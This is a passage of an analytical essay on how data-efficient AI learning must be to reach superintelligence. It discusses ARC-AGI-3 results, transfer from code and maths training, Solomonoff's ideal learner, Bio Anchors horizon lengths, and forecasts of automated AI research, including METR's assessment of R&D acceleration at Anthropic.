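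When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best score was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In July, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a score of 30.16% for Opus 5. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra on the Standard harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game, and the Standard harness carries forward only the notes that each model chooses to keep.

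Astra scored 99.9% on another harness, the Provider Adapter, which also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown how much these two features helped an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's 7.8%, which some reports compared with Astra's 99.9%, came from the Standard harness. Poor memory can apparently explain much of what looks like poor learning within a session.

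With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing far more exploration than people, even after it learned to finish the games.

*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (November 2026) reports that a smaller system scored 16.53 on the hidden games of a public competition, where programs have nine hours and no internet access. This score isn't comparable with Astra's because the games and conditions differ. The paper attributes the difficulty mainly to perception, whereas the benchmark's designers had concluded that frontier models perceive the grids well enough. The designers based this on one game in which a hand-built harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. The same harness didn't help at all in another game.

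ARC Prize says that Astra's result is not proof of AGI, because the games are small and predictable and have definite goals. The same action always has the same effect in these games, whereas a customer may react differently to the same offer on different days. The games also don't change while the player thinks, and the player never has to remember what it learned a month earlier.

The action count also leaves out everything a model learned before the game began. Developers can generate millions of similar games and train on them, and the test would then measure data coverage instead of learning. The ARC Prize Foundation believes this happened, intentionally or not, with its two earlier benchmarks. Google's Gemini 3 used the correct colours for the numbers in a puzzle although nobody had told it which colour stood for which number. The Decoder considers targeted data and reinforcement learning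 plausible reasons for Claude Opus 5's improvement, which Anthropic hasn't explained. Such training can't simply supply the answers, because the hidden games differ from the public ones, but better preparation may explain as much of the rise from 0.50% to 62.7% as a better ability to learn.

### Whether computing pays for the savings

Within a single method, doing more computation on each real sample often improves sample efficiency. EfficientZero V2 did better at difficult tasks, such as making a simulated four-legged robot walk, when it considered 32 imagined steps before each move instead of 8. Larger versions of Dreamer 4's predecessor needed less data. Training Dreamer 4's models for one video game took between 256 and 1,024 of Google's AI chips.

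But a better method can save both data and computing. EfficientZero V2 used only 8 imagined steps and beat an older search that used 50. A small amount of extra practice on the cellular automata sped up training on text. Repeating text saves only data, since four passes over a trillion tokens take about as much computing as one pass over 4 trillion.

Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 don't fit a simple trade either:

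| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% for $49,791 | 96.7% for $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,166 | 98.0% for $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% for $48,090 | 98.4% for $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% for $37,317 | 98.4% for $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |

On the Standard harness, the best run was also the cheapest. A model that does more reasoning before each move probably needs fewer moves, so it can cost less overall. Price is only a rough measure of the computing used, but all of these runs were expensive by human standards. The 99.9% run cost about $340 for each of the 55 games in the test set, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game, before bonuses.

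The trade is more worthwhile the more money or time a real sample takes. Spending $340 on thinking makes little sense if another attempt at a bug fix costs $7.50, but it is well worth it if the next sample is a product launch that takes six months.

Byrnes, who proposed the fairer driving comparison, objects to using such methods to show that AI learns as efficiently as people. AlphaZero played about 40 million games against itself. Even if it could have learned the rules from 100 real games and simulated the rest, he would still count all 40 million. People also rehearse conversations mentally, but that takes time, and nobody has time to rehearse millions. His objection is fair if the question is how the brain learns. But a robotics company mostly needs to know how many hours of real recordings to buy, and simulated practice doesn't add to that total.

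### Better learners or better data

Patel bases his doubts about progress in sample efficiency on how quickly competitors catch up. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he cites an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. He argues that competitors can copy good data by collecting a model's answers, but they can't copy its architecture or training tricks that way. If those were responsible for most of the progress, catching up should take longer.

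The argument is suggestive, but tricks can also spread quickly. Researchers publish papers and change jobs, and some companies that release open models describe their methods in detail.

Forethought describes software progress as getting the same capabilities from less computing and less data, but it concedes that a large part of the measured gains may come from better data. These claims are compatible, since a model may learn more from each token because it has a better learning algorithm or because its developer removed the useless tokens.

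To separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better data, someone would have to train models with both old and new algorithms on both old and new data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 2020 algorithm needs a trillion tokens of 2020 text to reach some level of skill, and a 2026 algorithm needs 100 billion tokens of 2026 text. If the 2020 algorithm needs 200 billion tokens of the 2026 text, then better data cut the requirement to a fifth and the better algorithm halved what remained.

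Atari 100k comes close to such a test for games, because every program gets the same number of decisions and has to collect its own data. Learning algorithms for games have clearly become more sample-efficient, with the median score rising from 14% of the human advantage for SimPLe in 2019 to 109% for the first EfficientZero in 2021 and 129% for the second version in 2024.

Patel cites no comparable test for language models. *Pre-training under infinite compute* achieved its fivefold saving by changing the training recipe while keeping the text the same, so standard training had evidently learned much less from the text than it could have. This supports his account of the past, in which developers had little reason to use text well because they could easily get more. It also suggests that they can still make progress once they have a reason to try.

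## How much sample efficiency general superintelligence would need

Better training recipes can cut the text a model needs about fivefold. Whether a saving of that size is enough depends on the field. Suppose a field takes n samples to master with today's methods and yields r usable samples a year. A developer who wants to master it in T years can collect rT samples, so the learner must manage with fewer samples than today by a factor of

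g = n/(rT)

If g is 1 or less, today's methods are good enough.

Recording people at work, an idea from Forethought, would increase r. If 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and wore head cameras for four months, they would provide about 330 years of experience per job (1,000 × 4/12).

Nobody has measured n for most jobs. As an invented example, suppose today's methods would need 10,000 years of recorded work:

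| Who records | For how long | Experience collected | Required gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 workers | 4 months | 33,000 years | None |
| 1,000 workers | 4 months | 330 years | 30 |
| One worker | 3 years | 3 years | 3,300 |
| One worker | 4 months | 4 months | 30,000 |

Suppose a person takes three years to learn this job. After a 30-fold improvement, an AI would still need about 110 times as much experience as a person, but 1,000 workers could supply that much in four months. If only one person does the job, an AI that learns as efficiently as a person would have to watch them for three years. To finish in four months, it would have to learn from a ninth of the experience a person needs.

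The formula is optimistic in two ways. Recordings can be less useful than practice because, as Genewein and colleagues point out, watching someone else's decisions may not be enough to learn how to make them. For example, a mechanic may replace a bearing because of a vibration that the camera doesn't pick up, so the decision looks arbitrary in the recording. T also can't be shorter than the time it takes to see results, which can be years in medicine or management.

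Superintelligence raises n further. A group of 1,000 workers includes, on average, one from the top 0.1%, but a learner can't tell which decisions to copy without knowing how each one turned out. To surpass everyone in the group, it must also try things that aren't in any of the recordings.

### Three routes to breadth

A superintelligence has to master nearly every field. Developers could gather data for each one, which increases r. They could rely on skill in one field carrying over to others, which reduces n wherever it works. Or they could build a learner that picks up every field as fast as a person does.

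Gathering data on ordinary jobs would be expensive but feasible. The US government's classification lists 867 occupations, so recording 1,000 people in each would require 867,000 people. Paying them for four months at $50,000 a year each would cost about $14 billion, less than OpenAI was projected to spend on computing for research and development in 2026. But employers would have to allow cameras, and the classification is coarse. It treats lawyers as a single occupation, though a divorce lawyer would need a lot of practice before handling patents.

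A learner as fast as a person would need much less data, but at three years per occupation, a single learner would still need 2,600 years to learn every occupation on the list. Copies could learn them in parallel, and Genewein and colleagues would count a collective of millions of copies as a single superintelligence. The fields with the slowest feedback would then determine how long the learning takes.

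Transfer between fields would be the cheapest route, because developers already give models enormous amounts of practice at coding and mathematics.

### Whether practice at code and mathematics carries over

Researchers have measured transfer by training a model on one subject and testing it on others. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of a 14-billion-parameter Alibaba model on mathematics problems alone, one by reinforcement learning and the other by imitating correct solutions written by a larger model. The table shows average scores in percent.

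| Tests | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 |
| Science, coding, planning and medicine | 30.2 | 51.0 | 45.3 |
| Conversation, instructions and everyday knowledge | 45.7 | 53.2 | 21.1 |

Imitation made the model much worse at non-mathematical tasks, while reinforcement learning improved it in every category. But two-thirds of the gain in the second row came from one set of planning questions, where the score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. The starting score may have been low because the original model often failed to give its answer in the required form. On medical questions, the score rose only from 37.6% to 40.2%.

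*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found even less transfer to professional fields. It compared 18 publicly available models with the same models before reinforcement learning. The training had raised accuracy by an average of 2.87 points in the subjects it covered and lowered it by 3.19 points in others. Because the developers had used different methods, Hu and colleagues also trained three copies of one small model, each on 40,000 problems. Training on mathematics helped with coding and vice versa, but neither helped with law, finance or medicine. Training on those subjects transferred better to mathematics and coding.

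Other experiments gave conflicting results about which subjects help each other. *REASONING GYM* (2025) reports that practice at algorithmic puzzles improved algebra by 29.1% and geometry by 22.3%. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), mathematics training helped with puzzles but often made models worse at coding.

The pattern probably arises because reinforcement learning mostly brings out skills that a model half-learned in pretraining. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that models improved readily at mathematics, coding and science after training on other subjects. They improved at logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables, which are rarer in pretraining text, mainly when trained on them directly. If this explanation is right, transfer is weakest in fields with few written records, which are also the fields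 that need it most.

Work without a single right answer needs its own training too. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), a model trained on mathematics gained 24.4 points on a coding test, although it had practiced on almost no programming. But models with nearly identical accuracy on checkable problems scored from 29.9 to 61.2 on an open-ended test, depending on whether their training had rewarded good open-ended answers.

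Those experiments mostly used short questions. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (October 2026), researchers trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a much stronger model, on 1,700 expert-built coding tasks. It improved on all six outside benchmarks, by 4.7 to 20 points. The researchers concluded that the model learned a way of finishing work rather than new knowledge of any subject.

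That kind of skill could help an AI in many jobs. However, the 20-point gain came from SWE-Marathon, a benchmark of projects that take hours, where the model went from completing 1 of 20 tasks to 5. If training had made no difference, the trained model would still get at least five of the six total successes by chance about 9% of the time. The named benchmarks also involve work with software, so the results provide little evidence about skills such as negotiating or nursing. According to *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), most openly published research still trains models on one domain, usually code or mathematics, and reports gains in that domain.

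None of these experiments measured how many fewer samples a model needs to learn a second field, so they can't provide a value for g. They suggest that a model can carry general habits, such as checking its work, from one field to another, but that a developer will still have to teach it much of what is specific to each profession.

### Learning once and copying

An AI may not need to learn as efficiently as a person, because a developer can copy what one system has learned, while each person has to start again. If two million American teenagers learn to drive each year with 20 hours of practice each, together they practice for 40 million hours every year, almost four times as long as Waymo's cars had driven in total by June 2026.

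If a person needs h years to learn a job and N people have to learn it, they need Nh years between them. An AI that needs n years uses less experience in total when

N > n/h

Suppose an AI needs 10,000 years of experience to learn a job that a person learns in three. Training the AI once and copying it takes less experience in total than training people if more than 3,333 people would have had to learn the job. The United States has over a million accountants, so even a learner thousands of times less efficient than a person could be worth training for accountancy. A hundred thousand working copies would also gather 100,000 years of experience every year, provided they were already good enough for anyone to employ.

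Steven Byrnes, who proposed the fairer driving comparison, thinks this way of learning is very different from how people learn. In an online exchange, he imagined an AI that has to run a restaurant. He said people who expect today's language models to lead to AGI typically describe a research project in which developers would train the AI on emails and files from many successful restaurateurs, or build a simulated restaurant where it could practise. Human restaurateurs don't prepare this way. Byrnes objected that such projects are often slow or expensive, and sometimes impossible because the data don't exist.

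His opponent agreed that the difference was real but doubted it would much affect the pace of AI progress. He argued that people too would build training data for themselves if they could learn something once and use it in thousands of places. He thought restaurant work was easy enough that an AGI probably wouldn't need a simulator, though practising in one might still improve its work enough to make the simulator worth building.

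He is right about restaurant work in general, since thousands of restaurants need someone who can plan a menu or calculate the cost of a dish. Copying helps less with *local* knowledge, which Patel thinks most jobs depend on. One restaurant's oven burns everything on the left, its fish supplier is unreliable on Mondays, and its regulars complain if the soup changes. Here N is 1, so an AI that needs more experience than a person has no other copies to share the extra learning with.

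Work that changes is also difficult to learn. If what a learner knows goes out of date after L years, its learning time T must be much less than L. Suppose a learner needs 100 years of experience with a set of tax rules that lasts one year. With 100 accountants to learn from, it finishes just as the rules expire. It needs 1,200 to finish within a month. A person who can read the new rules and apply them the next day has a large advantage.

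Byrnes's strongest example is that people often do things nobody has done before. He argues that they have no samples to learn from, so the term "sample efficiency" is misleading. His opponent replied that one can still compare how well an AI and a person learn from the same experience, though the comparison is meaningless where no learning takes place. Even pioneers usually learn as they go. The Wright brothers had no example of powered flight to copy, but they had flown gliders and tested about 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel.

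New work matters more for superintelligence than for ordinary automation. A company can replace much of its staff with copies of an AI that learned slowly from old records. To surpass the best research organisations, those copies would have to do work for which no records exist, and running more of them would not make up for failing to learn quickly from the first few results.

### What no learner can avoid

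Some data requirements don't depend on the learner at all. Suppose a company's sales pitch succeeds with 50% of customers, and a new pitch might succeed with 51%. An AI tries the new pitch on n customers and adopts it if more than 50.5% of them buy. By chance, the observed share typically differs from the true one by about 0.5/√n, its standard deviation. To keep the risk of each kind of mistake at 5%, the threshold has to be 1.645 standard deviations from both 50% and 51%:

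0.005 = 1.645 × 0.5/√n

n = (1.645 × 0.5/0.005)² ≈ 27,000

If the AI can stop as soon as the answer is clear, it needs about 13,000 customers on average. If it doesn't know the old pitch's success rate and must measure that too, it needs two groups of 54,000. Larger effects are much easier to detect, and an improvement from 50% to 60% takes only about 270 customers. No amount of intelligence can reduce these numbers if the only evidence is a list of sales and refusals, but a better learner can look for richer evidence, for example by asking customers why they refused.

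Hidden facts set a different kind of limit. If the owner of a safe chose its six-digit code at random from the million possibilities, even a superintelligence would need about 500,000 attempts on average, because each wrong guess rules out only one code. A yes-or-no answer can rule out at most half the possibilities, so an AI that could ask whether the code was below 500,000, and keep halving the range, would need 20 questions. To open the safe in far fewer attempts than guessing takes, the AI needs another source of information, such as a microphone that picks up the sound of the lock's mechanism.

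In the 1960s, the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff worked out how well an ideal learner could do with unlimited computing. The learner starts with every computer program that might be producing its observations. It gives each program of L bits a starting weight of 2^−L, so shorter programs count for more and the weights add up to at most 1. To predict whether the next observation will be a 0 or a 1, the learner chooses the value predicted by the programs with more total weight. After seeing the observation, it discards every program that was wrong.

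If nothing in the world is random, a short argument limits its mistakes. Whenever the learner is wrong, programs with at least half of the remaining weight were wrong too. After m mistakes, at most 2^−m is left. The shortest correct program, with a length of K bits, is never discarded, so:

2^−K ≤ 2^−m

m ≤ K

If the rules of a video game fit into 1,000 bytes, the ideal learner makes at most 8,000 wrong predictions, however long it watches. In a world with randomness, a similar result limits the total gap between its predictions and the true probabilities. Genewein and colleagues note that no learner makes fewer mistakes on average across all computable worlds. They also explain that nobody can build the ideal learner because no computer can carry out the full calculation, and that the simplest approximations need rapidly growing amounts of computing for each further improvement.

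The bound is also weaker outside games, because hidden facts make the correct program longer. If each of a town's 10,000 residents prefers tea or coffee for no discernible reason, the program needs about 10,000 extra bits to list their preferences. The ideal learner would guess wrong for about half of the residents as it met them.

### Three frames of a falling apple

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks people greatly underestimate how much an ideal learner could do with very little data. In his 2008 story *That Alien Message*, the average person has an IQ of 140, and the stars begin to flicker in a pattern, transmitting one bit per second. The first picture, about four million bits, takes seven weeks to arrive, and the next arrives ten years later. By the third, physicists have worked out much of how objects move in the senders' universe, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they expected.

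Yudkowsky concludes that a superintelligence with a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple, though it might still prefer Newton's theory. He accepts that each bit of information can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, but argues that even Einstein came nowhere near that limit.

A computational physicist who writes under the name titotal replied that the frames don't contain the necessary evidence. In Newton's theory, all masses attract each other, so two apples side by side should drift towards each other as they fall. For apples of 100 grams half a metre apart, the force is less than three trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes each apple several billion times harder. In ten seconds, the attraction would move each apple about a nanometre, or a millionth of a pixel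 if one pixel covers a millimetre. No webcam could detect that, even though it is about ten times further than titotal calculated.

The apple's acceleration is visible but has many possible explanations. The ground might pull on everything equally, or the camera might be in an accelerating spaceship. To explain the fall as Newton did, the AI would have to assume that an object about 10²⁵ times heavier than the apple was just out of view. To confirm Einstein's theory, astronomers needed to measure effects such as the slow turning of Mercury's orbit, which differs from Newton's prediction by about a hundredth of a degree per century.

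A standard rule of probability shows why more intelligence doesn't help here:

odds after seeing the video = odds before × (probability of the video under theory A ÷ probability under theory B)

If both theories predict the same pixels, the fraction equals 1 and the odds don't change. The learner can then rely only on its initial preference for simpler explanations. A complete explanation must also describe the camera, the planet and the apple, which probably takes far more bits than the law of gravity, so simplicity may not favour the true law either. At the end of the essay, titotal reveals that the example pictures of an apple and some grass were computer graphics, made without using Newton's or Einstein's laws of gravity.

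Yudkowsky's defenders can reply that he only claimed the AI would *consider* general relativity. It plausibly would, because the theory's equations are short and a powerful enough system could list it among many others. The AI could also learn a good deal about light from the shadows, colours and reflections in the frames. But a satellite navigation system has to correct its clocks using the right theory, so a long list of candidates isn't enough to build one.

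Nothing in this dispute rules out a superintelligence that learns faster than people. It could notice patterns in old measurements that people had missed, or design an experiment that settles a question at the first attempt. In the 1790s, Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between lead balls by hanging a rod from a wire, inside a case that kept out the wind. An AI might have thought of this in a second, but it would still have needed the lead, the wire and someone to build the case. As titotal also points out, a real AI wouldn't start from three frames, since it could read what people have already discovered.

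### Effective horizon length

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report, often called Bio Anchors, forecast when developers could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The forecast already accounted for slow and noisy feedback. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* quotes her definition of *effective horizon length*, the amount of data a model must process, on average, before one can tell with a given confidence whether a small change to the model has improved or worsened its performance.

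The length grows when an action's consequences are slow to appear or more random, when success is rarely visible, or when rare situations matter a great deal. A single number therefore covers the delay before a harvest, the 27,000 customers needed to identify a slightly better sales pitch, and the millions of miles between serious crashes.

Cotra measured the horizon in *subjective seconds*. One subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in a second, or three to four words of reading. Her formula for the computing needed is:

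training computation = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of arithmetic operations the model performs per subjective second, H is the horizon length and P is the number of parameters. A model of that size needs K × P^α samples, where K and α are estimated from machine learning experiments. H therefore plays the same role as time per sample in the learning-time relation. A skill that gives feedback after a year takes about 32 million times as much computing to learn as one that gives feedback after a second.

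Cotra didn't know which horizon transformative AI would require, so she considered three ranges. Epoch AI gives these figures in a 2022 summary of her report:

| Horizon | Subjective time | Typical training computation, in operations | Weight in the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long | 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |

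Cotra gave the other 35% to estimates based on evolution, the genome and a human lifetime, and to the possibility that all her methods' estimates were too low. Even the short-horizon figure was 40 million times what Google used for PaLM, a leading language model in 2022. With expected improvements in chips, algorithms and budgets, her median date was 2050.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* looks back on the forecast and considers a date in the 2050s no longer plausible. According to the essay, Cotra underestimated the yearly growth of effective computing, which combines spending, cheaper chips and better algorithms. That error doesn't show whether she chose the right horizons. Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* accepts most criticisms of the report's details but defends the method as a way to set rough limits on the date.

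Nobody can measure horizon length for a skill such as running a company. Cotra called it her largest source of uncertainty, since it could be anywhere from one second to a billion seconds. Its definition also describes an amount of data, while the formula needs time per sample, so using the formula requires assuming that a second of human experience always corresponds to the same amount of data.

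An AI may also be able to complete long projects without having practised on projects of that length. The AI Futures Project points out that Mark Zuckerberg had never practised the twenty-year task of building a global company. He built Facebook one stage at a time, using skills that apply to shorter tasks, such as programming, hiring and raising money, and his ability to plan and learn from setbacks. If an AI can combine skills in the same way, it could succeed at a twenty-year project after training mostly on tasks that take hours or days. There is some evidence for this in models that now complete software tasks lasting many hours, even though they spent most of their training predicting the next token.

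The formula also counts computation but leaves out the time spent waiting. It gives the same result for a simulated year, which a developer with enough chips can run in minutes, as for a real year.

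## Whether automated AI research could produce a more efficient learner

Forecasters who expect superintelligence within a few years mostly expect AI companies to automate their own research first, because AI can easily get a lot of practice at programming. They expect the automated researchers to then invent a learner that masters other fields from little data, since they don't expect today's learning methods to master every field.

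The automated researchers would themselves start out as inefficient learners, so they would have to invent a system that learns more efficiently than they do.

### Data efficiency in AI 2027

The best-known version of this plan is the AI 2027 scenario, published in April 2025. In it, an AI company fully automates coding in early 2027 and has a superintelligence by the end of that year.

A reader asked whether the scenario's AIs speed up AI research before they learn efficiently, and one of the authors confirmed that they do. The AIs begin 2027 "only about as data-efficient as they are today", meaning 2025, and improve during the year, "reaching superhuman data-efficiency by the end". The reader had described some odd consequences of a world where AI does research but still learns slowly, such as repair technicians becoming extremely valuable because they deal with faults that nobody has recorded.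 The author replied that this period would be too short for such consequences to appear, and the reader wanted to bet against that.

The prediction is hard to check because its authors never defined it precisely. According to a footnote in the scenario, one of its systems in autumn 2027 is about 4,000 times less *compute*-efficient than the human brain. The authors had planned to give a figure for data efficiency too, but had trouble deciding on a good definition.

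Other parts of the scenario are easier to compare with events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on measurable quantities was about 65% as fast as predicted, which Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to about 75%. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70–90% of the predicted rate. In November Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was already speeding up AI progress by more than the scenario had predicted, and that events were five months ahead of the scenario on that measure. These comparisons provide little evidence about data efficiency, which stays roughly unchanged in the scenario until 2027.

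At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo named data efficiency and learning on the job as the two most plausible limitations of current AI. He wouldn't have been very surprised if progress so far had covered only a small fraction of the distance to human level. But he wasn't sure that AI research needs either. A company could collect experience from all its working agents, give them enormous files of notes and retrain them often. He expected better learners to follow soon after this sped up research.

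### From automated coder to superintelligence

The AI Futures Model turns the plan into a calculation with three stages. AI first automates coding. It then matches the best human researchers in research taste, the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. Finally, it improves itself without human researchers.

To date the automated coder, the model's builders originally extended METR's time horizons into the future. In August the AI Futures Project added two other methods. One uses the revenue of AI companies, and the other uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the companies' programmers. In a simple version of the uplift method, the part of the uplift above 1 grows exponentially. If u is the uplift today, U is the uplift at which AI could replace the programmers, and d is the doubling time in months, then

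months until the automated coder = d × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1))

Kokotajlo's estimates in August were u = 2, U = 20 and d = 5, which put the automated coder 21 months away, in May 2028. Today's uplift, u, is uncertain. METR had measured speed-ups of only 1.04 to 1.2, but considered these too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Even with u = 1.2, the automated coder arrives only a year later.

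Automating coding helps research only up to a point, because a company still has a limited number of chips for experiments. Better research taste gets more out of each experiment. Lifland estimates that a top researcher's experiments are worth about four times as much as a median researcher's. According to the AI Futures Project, preliminary tests by P-Zero Research suggest that Claude Opus 5 already matches human experts in taste on tasks with checkable answers. These tasks probably don't include the large, expensive experiments where good taste matters most.

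Once AI has replaced the human researchers, the speed of the last stage depends on whether each doubling of research speed takes less time than the one before. Call the ratio between successive doubling times b. If the first doubling takes four months, an invented figure, then

time for n doublings = 4 × (1 + b + b² + … + bⁿ⁻¹) months

| Ratio b | Five doublings | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 11 months | 13 months |
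| 1 | 20 months | 40 months |
| 1.2 | 30 months | 104 months |

With b = 0.7, infinitely many doublings would fit into 13.3 months, so the model also needs an upper limit on intelligence. AI 2027 assumed b was about 0.7. In the model's December 2025 version, the median b was 1.2 if only research taste improves, but b was below 1 in 38% of simulations and below 0.7 in 17%. A growing supply of chips makes the model's takeoffs faster than the table suggests. In August the group slowed them a little by including the time needed to train a new system before anyone benefits from better software.

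The model has no variable for data, but its next milestone depends on a large assumption about how AI learns in other fields. The milestone is an AI that matches top experts in virtually every cognitive field, defined as one that could automate 95% of remote jobs if given three months to prepare and the resources of a large technology company. It would therefore have to learn almost all those jobs from data that a company already has or can collect in that time.

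The forecasts have moved a lot. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, by AI Futures Project, records that Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 in April 2025 to 2030 in November. At the end of that year, his median for the superhuman AI researcher was 2031. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave medians for the automated coder of mid-2028 for Kokotajlo and mid-2030 for Lifland. By August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. In November, Lifland and colleagues all considered a superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would match top experts in virtually every field before 2028, provided nobody deliberately slows development.

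Lifland and his co-authors had calculated from METR's study of Anthropic that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had put the chance of this below 4%. They then kept only the simulations that matched the new figure, and in these the superhuman AI researcher arrives in February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The filtered result is the least convincing of these, because it relies on a model that had just been far off and on the few simulations that happened to match.

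### How much AI speeds up research at Anthropic

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), researchers spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data, including results from unreleased models. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that they also interviewed about 15 employees.

Anthropic combines its models' benchmark scores into an index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025 this index has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.74, close to the figure Lifland and his co-authors used.

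Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and that it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which would exaggerate the change. Still, the result surprised people who follow the subject closely. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

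Anthropic's employees gave much higher numbers. In informal polls, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats this as very weak evidence. In May METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, its coarse questions and the way it framed them. Even if the employees were right, the company wouldn't progress 12 times as fast. If a project consists half of work that AI speeds up 12-fold and half of waiting for experiments, the whole project gets faster by a factor of only

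1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/12) ≈ 1.8

People still direct the research. In a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. A new learning algorithm would be that kind of contribution. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI hopes by March 2028 to have an AI researcher that can advance deep learning.

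METR's study also leaves open whether Anthropic's models have become better learners. The index would rise faster if the models learned more from each sample, but also if AI helped the company write ten times as many practice tasks. McCandlish defended Anthropic's redactions by arguing that the details could show competitors how to go faster. Because the index covers well-defined tasks that are easy to check, its growth could have doubled without any change in fields where feedback is slow.

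METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in algorithms, computing or data over the next 12 months. But it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the study, according to Infobae, and wasn't confident in this conclusion.

### Three kinds of data shortage

Forethought examines how a lack of data could interrupt the plan. A company may need more of the data it already has, such as similar coding tasks. It may need better data, such as harder tasks or better examples of the same skills. Or it may need data on a skill that its current data don't show at all. For example, a company with thousands of finished financial models may have no record of how analysts build one.

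| Phase | Quantity | Quality | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automating AI research | Already limits gains from pretraining | Already limits gains from pretraining | Could cause a long delay if skills carry over poorly |
| Software intelligence explosion | Not a serious problem | Harder to improve beyond the best human data | No human writing about newly invented methods |
| Broad deployment | Small problem for a learner as efficient as a person | Small problem, since people also learn from messy data | Companies have to provide records of their work |

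Forethought is least confident about the first phase. AI companies have plenty of code but far fewer records of good research judgement. If training an AI on one research task does little to improve it at others, developers may have to record researchers' screens or build practice tasks for most of the work researchers do.

Patel takes AI companies' spending on task-by-task training as a sign that they don't expect a human-like learner soon. Forethought replies that companies need this training to automate AI research, not to teach today's algorithms every job in the economy, and that the automated researchers can then replace it with a better method.

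This explains why companies buy so many coding tasks, but not why OpenAI reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as examples, since AI research doesn't require investment banking. The company may want the revenue sooner, or it may not be counting on the plan. As the forecasts get shorter, such training has less time to pay for itself, so continued heavy spending on banking or law through 2027 would support Patel.

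### The cost of inventing something new

In Forethought's account, the second phase begins when a company's AIs alone would make about as much progress as its human researchers would without any AI developed after 2020. The AIs would be faster, more numerous and more knowledgeable than the people, but would probably still need far more data to learn something new.

Language models learn about AI research largely from human writing. They learn how the Transformer, the network design behind current models, works from millions of blog posts, tutorials and programs that explain or use it. If AI invents an equally important design, that material won't exist yet. The next model can read the paper that introduces the design, but an inefficient learner gets little from one paper. AI might therefore be worse than people at using the methods it invents, even if it matches them at using methods it learned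 from human writing.

Forethought calls this the *paradigm tax*. For each new method, a company can have AI generate a large and varied collection of examples, though models often learn less from such synthetic data than from human text. It can also improve how models learn within a session. The tax disappears once models learn as efficiently as people, but Forethought expects that to happen only late in the explosion. The tax is therefore highest while AI is still searching for the efficient learner.

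AI systems may have less difficulty learning to use a new learning algorithm than Forethought fears, if a few pages can explain it. Current models already learn quickly within a session, as GPT-6 Astra did in ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games. But using a new algorithm well may require more, such as knowing whether a failure comes from a bug or from the idea itself. Human researchers usually learn this over months of work with a method.

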